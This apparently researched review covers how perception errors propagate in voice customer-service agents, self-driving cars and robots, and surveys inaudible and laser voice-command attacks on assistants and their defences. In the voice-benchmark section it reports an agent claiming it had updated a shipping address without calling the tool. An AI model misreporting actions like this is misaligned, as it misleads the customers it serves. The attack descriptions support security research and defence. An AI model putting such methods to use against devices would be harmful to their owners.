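A single request gives the agent no chance to ask again. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in complete telephone conversations, using 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecoms customer-service tasks. Most of the team worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model played the caller and a speech synthesiser voiced its lines, while the agent used tools to look up and change records. To pass, the agent had to leave the database in the correct final state and give the caller the information the task required.

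In the clean condition, callers had American accents and waited their turn on a quiet line. The realistic condition added other accents, street and indoor noise, gaps in the sound, interruptions, coughs and remarks to people nearby.

| Model | Text | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI's Grok voice agent | – | 51% | 38% |
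| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini Live 2.5 | – | 31% | 26% |

The drop from 85% to 51% can't be attributed to speech alone, because GPT-5 is a different model that can reason for as long as it needs before replying. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, scored only three points higher from text than the best voice agent did from clean audio. In telecoms, it solved 34% of the tasks from text, while xAI's agent solved 58% from clean speech. The retail tasks are a better guide to the effect of mishearing because they depend heavily on names, e-mail addresses and order numbers. On those tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 76% from text, and the voice agents scored between 45% and 71% from clean audio.

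Ray and colleagues then added the difficulties one at a time to the retail calls.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Noise did the least harm and accents did the most on average, but nearly all the harm from accents was to two of the three companies' agents. xAI's agent lost 18 points, while Google's lost one. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the agents would perform with real speakers. xAI's agent gained four points when turn-taking was harder, but this is probably chance because it amounts to about five calls.

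"Turn-taking" here covers callers who interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm", cough or talk to someone else. Across all the realistic calls, OpenAI's model ignored only 6% of the sounds it should have ignored. Google's left nearly a third of the caller's turns unanswered, and xAI's interrupted callers 84 times per hundred turns. In one call, the customer said "Give me a moment" to somebody else and the agent replied, "Sure, take your time." This was a harmless version of the Portland mistake. A model that takes sound directly still has to work out whom the speaker is addressing.

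### How a misheard name stops a call

Two reviewers listened to 91 failed calls to find the first serious error in each. In 43 of the calls, the task was one that text models had completed but most voice agents had failed even with clean audio. The reviewers blamed the agent for 34 of these failures (79%). In the other 48 calls, most agents had completed the task with clean audio but failed it with realistic audio, and the reviewers blamed the agent for 43 (90%). They attributed the remaining failures in both groups to the simulated caller.

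| First serious error by the agent | Tasks that failed with clean audio | Tasks that failed only with realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Misheard words | 10 | 16 |
| Invented facts or actions | 6 | 6 |
| No response | 1 | 4 |
| Ran out of time | 4 | 1 |

Misheard words account for 26 of the agents' 77 errors, about a third. They had a large effect because they occurred while the agent was identifying the caller, which it has to do before changing an order. The agent typically looks up a name or e-mail address, and if one letter is wrong, the lookup finds no customer. The agent then can't go on to the order, the refund or the new address, so it fails the whole task even if it understood the request perfectly.

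The failed lookup shows that something is wrong but not which letter, so the agent has to ask again. Ray and colleagues instructed every agent to ask callers to spell names and e-mail addresses letter by letter, and to request the spelling again after a failed login. The agents still got the spelled versions wrong, and in realistic conditions some stopped responding after repeated failures. Ray and colleagues found that authentication was the main bottleneck in both groups of calls.

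A failed login is a missed action, which is usually better than a wrong one. Actions that the agent claims but never takes are worse for the customer, who has no reason to call back. In one call, the agent said it had updated the shipping address, but it had never called the tool.

### Scores since March 2026

The scores in that study come from old models and are well out of date. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update on the test, reports that the best voice score reached 67% in April 2026, up from 38% two months earlier, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts. Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, an independent ranking of speech models, has since listed several models above 67% on a newer version of the test called τ-Voice 2.0.

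| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 35% on realistic audio in the March study, so the two versions seem similarly difficult. The GPT-Live scores are slightly less comparable with the others because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, that system received extra instructions and a differently configured caller.

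Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Live's score more than doubled when it reasoned at length. GPT-Live-1 uses a separate model for reasoning and tools, and its score rose 15 points when that model was changed from Sol to Astra, which also ran at a higher effort setting. GPT-Realtime-2 gained less from extra reasoning, rising from 30.8% to 39.8% between its lowest and highest settings.

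Companies already rely on these systems. Riley (2026), covering the release of Grok Voice 3.0 for SiliconANGLE, reports that Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and, by the company's count, resolves roughly 70% of them without a person.

Models from the first half of the year, at least, still had trouble with exact names and codes. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) reduced the task to little more than collecting one missing value from a cooperative caller and saving it exactly. A text agent completed all 200 tasks. GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and the Grok model that scored 67% each did every task three times, once in ordinary conditions, once with heavy noise, and once with interruptions and restarts. They succeeded all three times on only 14% to 41% of tasks.

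Success varied widely with the kind of value. Pooled across the models, the share of tasks that succeeded all three times was 60% for dates, 30% for people's names, 8% for e-mail addresses and 2% for medicines. Dates follow a fixed pattern that rules out most mishearings. Medicine names are limited to a fixed list, but the agents didn't have it.

The agents often detected a doubtful value but failed to correct it. Grok's first attempt was wrong for 42% of values. It asked for a spelling or read the value back in 94% of those cases, but ended up with the right value in only 24% of the cases it checked. Agents often repeated the original error or made up a new value. When Ray and Barres prescribed a fixed routine of spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming, the share of tasks that succeeded all three times rose by 14 to 31 percentage points, but still reached only 37% to 54%. The routine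 added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

Calls that need several values are harder still. If each value has a 77% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a call that needs three values will have all of them right 46% of the time (0.77³). The measured rate was 53%.

### Where the boundary goes

The τ-Voice results don't show whether a cascade would have done better, because Sierra had not published that comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which is based on calls with human participants, gives some indication. In September 2026, it listed a standard cascade from ElevenLabs at 90.5% of tasks completed, while audio-native models ranged from 57.1% for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic to 94.7% for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. A task counted as complete only if every final tool call had the right arguments and there were no unintended actions. These tasks, such as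 booking a dental appointment, were evidently easier than those in τ-Voice, since GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 85.1% of them. The quality of the particular system clearly matters more than whether it produces a transcript.

An audio-native model removes one boundary. Tone and alternative readings can influence its decision, and the Korean results suggest that this helps most when the sound is poor. But a tool call needs one exact value. A customer database can't search for "Perris or possibly Paris", so the model eventually has to turn an uncertain sound into definite letters. Xu and colleagues call this the "commitment boundary", where an interpretation that the system could still revise becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can carry out. An audio-native model can wait until it fills in the tool call's argument, which gives it more evidence than a cascade, which commits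 to the words when it writes the transcript. But other components then receive the value without any indication of how uncertain it was, much as they would receive a transcript.

Systems such as GPT-Live also reintroduce a boundary between components, because the voice model passes harder work to a separate reasoning model. OpenAI tells developers to test separately whether the voice model delegated the right work, whether the backend completed the right action, and whether the voice model reported the result accurately. If the handover contains only the voice model's account of the request, the backend can't check a name against the original audio, just as the language model in a cascade can't.

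## How wrong detections lead vehicles and robots to act wrongly

A self-driving car must choose one interpretation of its surroundings many times a second, and a modular system discards some information at each stage.

| Stage | What it passes on | What later stages usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A label, a box and a confidence score for each object in the current frame | The image itself, and anything the detector missed |
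| Tracking | One track per object, with its position, speed and heading over time | Detections that did not fit a lasting track |
| Prediction | Likely future paths for each object | Any doubt about the label behind those paths |
| Planning | A path and speed for the car | The objects that the plan is meant to avoid |
| Control | Commands to the steering, throttle and brakes | – |

Tracking offers the best chance to correct a detection mistake because it compares frames. A tracker typically starts a track only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row, so it filters out a false detection that lasts one frame and keeps tracking a real car that the detector briefly misses.

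### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Every label below except the first came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

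| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | – |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
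| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever her label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The software also used the label to predict her path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay still, so none of the labels led it to predict that she would keep walking across the road. With a steady "pedestrian" label, it might have predicted this from her observed movement, although its design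 did not specifically account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The radar estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar registered her as an unknown object, which the software treated as new and without a known speed.

Uber had built in the braking delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), the software delayed braking for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and gave the operator time to intervene, but the software did not alert her. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

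The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

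After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

A wrong label could also affect tracking in systems other than Uber's. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that the open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware are less likely to match a detection to an existing track if the labels differ. When the researchers briefly gave a car the wrong label in recorded driving data, a widely used tracker dropped the car's track, and the next stage stopped predicting its path.

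### How much a detection error matters

Standard scores for detectors have the same weakness as the word error rate. As Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs a detector as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead calculated how hard the car would have to brake because of each error. If the car is closing on an object at speed *v*, the object is a distance *R* away, and the brakes take *t* seconds to respond, the steady deceleration needed to avoid a collision is:

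*a* = *v*² / 2(*R* − *vt*)

For a missed object, they took the highest value reached during the miss, because that is the most dangerous moment. For a phantom object, they multiplied the average deceleration by the time the phantom lasted, which gives the speed lost unnecessarily. One phantom in their data lasted 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required more than gentle braking, but the car would have lost 26 km/h over that time.

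In two public datasets of recorded drives, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and recordings can't capture how a car's reaction would have changed what it detected next. Kaul and colleagues don't present their method as a substitute for testing the whole driving system.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much harder the car in Tempe would have had to brake because of the delay. With the NTSB's times and speeds and a brake response of 0.3 seconds, stopping short of the woman would have required a deceleration of about 2 m/s² at the first detection, 5 m/s² at 2.5 seconds before impact and 11 m/s² at 1.2 seconds. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. By the time the software recognised an emergency, it was probably too late to stop, although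 hard braking would still have reduced the force of the impact.

### Fooling a detector and fooling a car

Research on attacks often tests only the detector. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would also make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with the attack patterns and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They then measured how often each detector recognised the sign, using at least 400 frames from each of nine distance bands.

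They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and ordinary steering and speed controllers. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Detector | Attack success against the detector | Stop signs run by the whole car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, first attack | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, second attack | 53.3% | 0% |
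| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

These zeros are for speeds at which the car stopped properly for an ordinary sign. The attacks failed because they worked mainly at long range. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLO v3 still recognised it in 90.4% of frames under the first attack, so the tracker had a firm track in time to brake.

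The success rates against the detector also overstate the attack's effect. YOLO v2 never recognised an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away, and five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 metres. Averaged in the same way, its miss rate for the ordinary sign was 66%, only five percentage points below the attack's success rate.

Tracking widens the gap further. Apollo drops a track only after six misses in a row. If a detector misses a sign in a share *p* of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in any given six consecutive frames is *p*⁶, which is under 2% when *p* is 50% and 89% when *p* is 98%. An attack therefore has to work almost continuously over the distance that matters. Real misses probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance at 50% is likely higher. Wang and colleagues' simulation dropped detections at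 random, so it may have made the tracker look somewhat better than it is.

The result also depends on the car's braking and tracker settings. When the simulated car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², the attack on YOLO v5 made it run the stop sign in 20% of approaches at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With firmer braking, at 6 m/s², the rate was zero with either tracker's settings. An existing attack that hides pedestrians was much more successful, causing collisions in about 47% of runs. When Wang and colleagues designed stop-sign attacks that took the whole car into account, the share of signs it ran rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The zero rates therefore reflect a weakness in those particular attacks, since the same car was still vulnerable to an adaptive one.

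Some of the same researchers later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They tried 30 combinations of car model, sign and attack, using four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They created the attacks using publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. The cars drove at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park, and an attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. Only two combinations worked, though both did so in all three attempts. This is a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

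Three of the four models turned out to remember signs by location. After seeing a sign for one second, they still remembered it a minute later and forgot it only on passing the place where it had stood. This makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, but it makes faking a sign easier, because one success is enough. If there are *n* independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*:

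chance of hiding a sign = *pⁿ*

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five moments and *p* at 50%, the chances are 3% and 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. It can't be the only reason, because both successful attacks were against a car with this memory, and every attack failed against the one car without it.

### Errors that tracking makes worse

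Tracking helps with brief errors, but it can also make an intermittent error continuous. If a phantom object shows up in most frames, the tracker fills the gaps and passes on an object that appears to be there the whole time. Prediction can then add to the error. Zhang and colleagues describe how a phantom vehicle at medium range, too far away to cause hard braking itself, can lead the software to predict a collision nearby.

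*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that produced errors consistent enough over time to pass through the later stages of the pipeline and cause unnecessary braking. The tests used public datasets and a limited set of driving systems, but they show why smooth movement is weak evidence that an object is where the detector placed it.

Real driving systems contain other filters that simplified tests leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may skip prediction for objects that are barely moving. Zhang and colleagues note that one published attack relies on making a parked car seem about to drive off, which would not work if the software never predicts paths for parked cars. Such small design choices can determine whether an error spreads, so results from one system may not hold for another.

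### When sensors disagree

Many vehicles combine data from cameras, lidar and radar, which is called sensor fusion. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then matches the results, for instance by checking whether a lidar box and a camera box overlap enough.

Combining data from several sensors makes an attack on just one of them less likely to succeed, since a camera may still detect an object that has vanished from the lidar data. But there is little evidence on how much this helps. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against fused sensors. In other studies, researchers have fooled a camera and lidar together, or used false lidar data to dominate the combined result. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point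 out in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that the method for reconciling conflicting data is itself a possible point of failure.

Any method of combining sensors has to trade missed objects against phantom ones. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of real objects and each report a phantom in 1% of frames, all independently. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an object, it misses only 1% of real objects but reacts to phantoms in about 2% of frames. If it reacts only when both sensors agree, it very rarely reacts to phantoms but misses 19% of real objects. In practice the errors are not independent. For example, detection, prediction and planning all rely on the car's estimate of its own position, so an error in that estimate can affect all three.

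Having more sensors is clearly not enough, since Uber's test car had all three kinds. Its systems recorded an object in the road for more than five seconds, but later stages discarded the object's history and then delayed braking. The Volvo system could have helped because it had its own sensors and its own route to the brakes. By contrast, in the simulation study *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the safety controllers received only the perception system's output, so they could not compensate for objects it missed.

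A backup also needs a clear rule for when it takes over. Before Uber could leave the Volvo system running, it had to change its radar frequencies and work with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The report is therefore weak evidence about how often the car would brake for objects that weren't there at 45 mph, the top speed in its earlier tests.

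### Robots that take spoken or written requests

A slow-moving robot has an easier fallback because it can usually stop and look again. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for requests such as "I am thirsty", where the robot has to work out which object would help. The language model GPT-5 decides what kind of object to look for, a detector lists the most likely candidates in the camera image, and GPT-5 chooses one. This process is slow, so a faster component takes over and compares the scene with stored examples about ten times a second. If it finds no suitable object, it returns the decision to the slower process.

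GPT-5 can't choose a cup that the detector left out, so AIDE explores by picking a place where the object might be, such as a fridge or a drawer, and moving closer. In test scenes where the detector could not find the object, AIDE planned correctly in 64% to 65% of cases, while the other systems that could explore did so in under 15%.

Xu and colleagues separate perception errors, where the robot has the right object but its estimate of the position is slightly off, from planning errors, where it has the wrong understanding of the task. In six tasks with a real robot arm on wheels, perception errors affected between 0.3% and 3.9% of frames and never stopped the robot from finishing. The next frame usually corrected them. At ten frames a second, the car in Tempe would have travelled two metres between frames, so it had much less room for this kind of correction. The robot figures may also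 understate perception errors, because Xu and colleagues counted frames only up to a successful grasp and so would have missed any error that ruined an attempt.

Planning errors were harder to fix. To measure this, Xu and colleagues ran each component alone on 400 test cases and examined the failures. The fast component detected 57% to 64% of its failures, depending on the test set. The slow component recovered from 41% to 42% of its own failures, with help from a person. The fast component detects a failure when it finds no suitable object, so it probably misses cases where the robot has chosen the wrong one with high confidence.

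## Voice commands that people cannot hear

In most of the failures described so far, a component misinterpreted an accurate recording or image. An inaudible voice command makes the microphone produce an inaccurate recording, so the assistant can carry out a command that nobody spoke even if the speech recogniser transcribes the recording perfectly. An audio-native model gives no protection, since it works from the same recording.

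### How an inaudible sound becomes recorded speech

In a typical phone microphone, a thin membrane moves with the air pressure and a circuit turns the movement into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a filter removes anything too high for people to hear, and a converter turns the rest into numbers. If the microphone were perfect, its output would be an exact scaled copy of the sound. Real microphones are slightly nonlinear, and engineers describe their response with a series:

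*y* = *Ax* + *Bx*² + *Cx*³ + …

Here *x* is the incoming sound and *y* is the electrical signal. *A* is the ordinary amplification, and *B* sets the size of the main distortion. The later terms are usually too weak to matter.

The squared term multiplies the signal by itself, which creates frequencies that were not in the original sound, including the differences between pairs of original frequencies. Two frequencies can both be too high to hear while their difference falls within the range of speech, so an inaudible sound can leave a copy of a voice in the audible range of the recording. The filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, where the copy forms, so it removes the original high-frequency sound but leaves the copy.

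Voice assistants were especially vulnerable because many did little to check who was speaking. Their designers relied on walls and locked doors to keep strangers out of range, and on the owner to notice anyone who spoke to the device.

### From a few centimetres to the next building

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) tested seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa, on 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car. They used inaudible commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode, play music on an Echo and change the navigation in an Audi. An unnoticed call would let the attacker listen to the room.

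In the main tests, a command counted as successful only if the assistant transcribed it exactly. By that standard, every model except the iPhone 6 Plus accepted commands once somebody had woken the assistant by hand. The range depended heavily on the hardware. Siri accepted commands from 175 centimetres away on an iPhone 4s but only from 4 centimetres on an iPhone 6s.

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, explained why the range was so short. Loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so turning up the volume makes the speaker itself produce an audible version of the command. The researchers used an array of speakers to keep this leakage too quiet to hear, and reached an Echo from about 7 metres and phones from about 9. They sent 984 commands to the Echo and 200 to phones, against 130 background noises. The attack still needed a clear line of sight, and an array of speakers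 is hard to hide.

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) hid a small device under a table and sent commands through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. This worked on 15 of 17 phone models, though Scientific American's *Ultrasonic Attack Device Hacks Phones through Solid Objects* reports that it worked on all 17. The two phones that resisted the attack both had curved backs. Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on one of them and on a vulnerable phone, and the results didn't change, so the resistant phone's body probably protected it.

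The attack's range also depended on the table's material. It reached 9 metres along a metal strip, the longest the researchers could buy, and about half a metre on fibreboard, but it failed on a plastic table. It also failed against the Amazon Echo and Google Home because the vibrations did not reach their microphones.

Noise in the room had less effect on commands sent through a table than on those sent through the air.

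| Background noise | DolphinAttack on an Apple Watch ("Turn on airplane mode") | SurfingAttack on a Google Pixel ("Read my message") |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 100% | 100% |
| Café | 80% | 90% |
| Street, or a busy restaurant or airport | 30% | 80% |

The devices and commands differ between the columns, so the comparison is only rough.

Yan and colleagues also hid a microphone under the table to pick up the assistant's replies, so the attacker could hold a conversation with it. In their demonstrations, a phone read out a passcode from a text message and called one of the owner's contacts, and the attacker then used a synthetic copy of the owner's voice to try to deceive that contact.

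Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, sent voice commands using light instead of sound. They found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to changes in a laser's brightness as if they were changes in air pressure. They aimed a laser at a device's microphone opening and sent it commands from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test. They also sent commands from another building and through closed windows. They showed that such commands could unlock a front door fitted with a smart lock, open a garage, buy goods online, and unlock and start cars linked to the owner's Google account.

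The attacker needs a clear view of the device, accurate aim and a device of the same model to study beforehand. An attacker on the street therefore cannot target a smart speaker that is not visible from outside.

These attacks all need special equipment close to the device or in sight of it. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) removed that requirement by using the victim's own loudspeakers. The attacker hides a signal in an app, a website or a video. When the signal plays, a phone's speaker can send a command to the phone's own microphone, or a computer's speaker can send one to a smart speaker in the same room.

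Ordinary loudspeakers can't play sounds far above the range of human hearing. NUIT therefore uses pitches near the top of that range, which most adults can't hear but, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, some children can. The longest distance between speaker and microphone was 4.6 metres. When the signal plays from the target phone's own speaker, it also has very little time to work, because assistants mute the speaker or lower its volume once they detect the wake word.

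*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) again tested attacks through tabletops, this time on six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Samsung Galaxy S24. Different pitches travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts a spoken command on its way to the phone. *SUAD* accounted for this distortion, which SurfingAttack had not done. Its median success rates were above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for the commands that followed. In the same tests, SurfingAttack woke the assistant at a median rate of no more than 74%.

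Half of the commands still succeeded at distances of 113 to 158 centimetres, depending on the table. The attacker needed a hidden device, a short recording of the victim's voice and data from the same kinds of table, so the attack might succeed less often on an unfamiliar table. But the results show that some phones from 2024 still had the flaw that Zhang and colleagues exploited in 2017.

### Would the victim notice?

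In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can hear these signals when a loudspeaker plays them. Thirty-two adults sat a metre from the speaker and listened to two recordings of the same background sound, one of which contained a hidden signal. They then heard another recording and had to decide which of the two it matched. They scored between 47.5% and 52.5% in each of five settings, from a quiet room to a street, and none of these scores differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. The youngest listener was 21, so the test did not cover children, who can hear higher pitches.

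The assistant's response is more likely to reveal an attack than the command itself, because the device may speak, light up or change what is on its screen. Yan and colleagues attacked five volunteers' phones in their laboratory after turning the volume down to its lowest settings. The volunteers heard and felt nothing, and noticed the attack only if they looked at the screen.

A silent response is harder to achieve with NUIT. Xia and colleagues found this possible only on devices with Siri, which has a separate volume control for its replies. Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant use one volume setting for replies and media, so muting the reply would also mute an attack played from the device's own speaker.

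An owner might also discover a command afterwards, because the Echo keeps a log of past commands that can be played back. Zhang and colleagues used this log to examine what their attack had left in the recording.

### Changing the microphone

The iPhone 6 Plus shows that hardware can resist these attacks. Zhang and colleagues could wake its assistant only from 2 centimetres away and could not get it to accept a command. NUIT failed on it too. Xia and colleagues traced this to a low-gain amplifier, which made the microphone's response less nonlinear. They don't recommend copying the design, because it also makes the assistant worse at picking up its owner's voice.

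A microphone could be designed to suppress ultrasound before it reaches the parts that distort it. Zhang and colleagues suggested this, as well as a circuit that would detect an ultrasonic command and subtract the copy that distortion creates in the recording, but they built neither. *MetaGuardian* (2025) proposes a defence made from acoustic metamaterials (materials whose structure controls how sound passes through them). It says that a filter ahead of the amplifier can help, but that there are practical difficulties in modifying commercial microphones and in attaching external filters.

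New microphones would not protect the devices people already own. Blocking ultrasound would not stop Light Commands, because the laser's brightness varies at the frequencies of ordinary speech and the microphone converts these variations directly into the command.

### Looking for traces in the recording

Along with a copy of the voice, the squared term produces weaker by-products that natural speech lacks, and software could look for them. Software detection is the cheapest defence for a manufacturer because an update could add it to existing devices. Four of the teams built a detector of this general kind.

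| Detector | What they tested it on | Result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 recordings of "Hey Siri" | All 14 correct | The trace it uses is missing from SurfingAttack |
| Roy and colleagues | Attacks in noise, some with deliberate evasion | Very few errors | NUIT's signal can evade it |
| Yan and colleagues | 54 attacks with different phones, tables and distances | Attacks scored clearly higher than genuine speech | Fails on phones that filter out the relevant pitches |
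| Xia and colleagues | Simulation only | No errors | Fails on devices that filter out the original signal |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence. A detector that got one clip in six wrong would still have an 8% chance of classifying all 14 correctly. The clips also contained only one phrase, spoken by voices from two speech synthesisers.

Roy and colleagues designed their detector with an adaptive attacker in mind. It looks for by-products at very low pitches, where speech has little energy. An attacker could try to mask them with noise at those pitches, but the noise would itself be a sign of an attack. This reasoning covers only attackers who add noise. Xia and colleagues report that a specially designed signal, such as their own, can get past both this detector and the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues.

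Their own detector uses evidence that should be harder to hide. If a microphone has recovered a command from high-pitched sound, that sound must have reached the microphone, so software can check whether the recording contains both the command and its high-pitched source. In practice, the source is often missing, because a filter meant to clean up the recording removes it but lets the command through. Ling and colleagues recorded such signals on three devices and found that two of them, an iPhone 14 Pro and a Hikvision device, filtered out the high-pitched sound before any software could examine it. Only the third, a Redmi Note 12 phone, kept it.

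### Comparing several microphones

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *EarArray*, found that differences in loudness between a smart speaker's microphones survive this filtering and can reveal an ultrasonic command. Speech from someone nearby reaches all the microphones at roughly similar strength. Ultrasound fades faster in air and bends less around obstacles, so when it arrives from one side, the microphones on the far side pick up much less of it. The recovered command is therefore loud in one microphone's recording and faint in another's.

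EarArray detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. The researchers tested the method on two microphone arrays they had built, one with three microphones to imitate a phone and one with five to imitate a smart speaker. Several of the researchers had also worked on DolphinAttack.

The accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences. If EarArray refused 1% of genuine commands, a person who gave ten commands a day would have one refused about every ten days. That is probably tolerable for switching on a light, and many owners would accept it for unlocking a door.

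Most phones already have the three microphones that EarArray needs, but apps generally can't get a separate recording from each one, so the manufacturer would have to build the check into the assistant. Some devices have too few microphones, including the Google Home, which had two.

EarArray's calculations are based on sound arriving through the air, so it might be less accurate against attacks through a table. A laser aimed at one microphone should leave the others almost silent, so a similar comparison might also expose Light Commands, although EarArray was designed only for ultrasound.

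### Jamming the command

Liu and colleagues object that a detector may flag a command only after the assistant has acted on it, and that switching off the microphone in response also stops the owner from giving commands. The first objection applies to detectors that run alongside the assistant. A detector that checked each recording before the recogniser received it could discard the command before the assistant acted.

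Their alternative is to have the phone's own speaker play a constant signal that people can't hear. When the room contains only normal speech, the signal amounts to faint high-pitched noise and has little effect on the recording. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the same microphone nonlinearity that makes the attack possible mixes the two signals, and the recovered command comes out garbled.

At 50 centimetres, SUAD's defence blocked more than 98% of attempts by each of three attacks: DolphinAttack, SurfingAttack and SUAD's own. It worked regardless of the attack's pitch and timing. When Liu and colleagues played genuine wake words 100 times with both an attack and the defence running, the assistant responded as usual.

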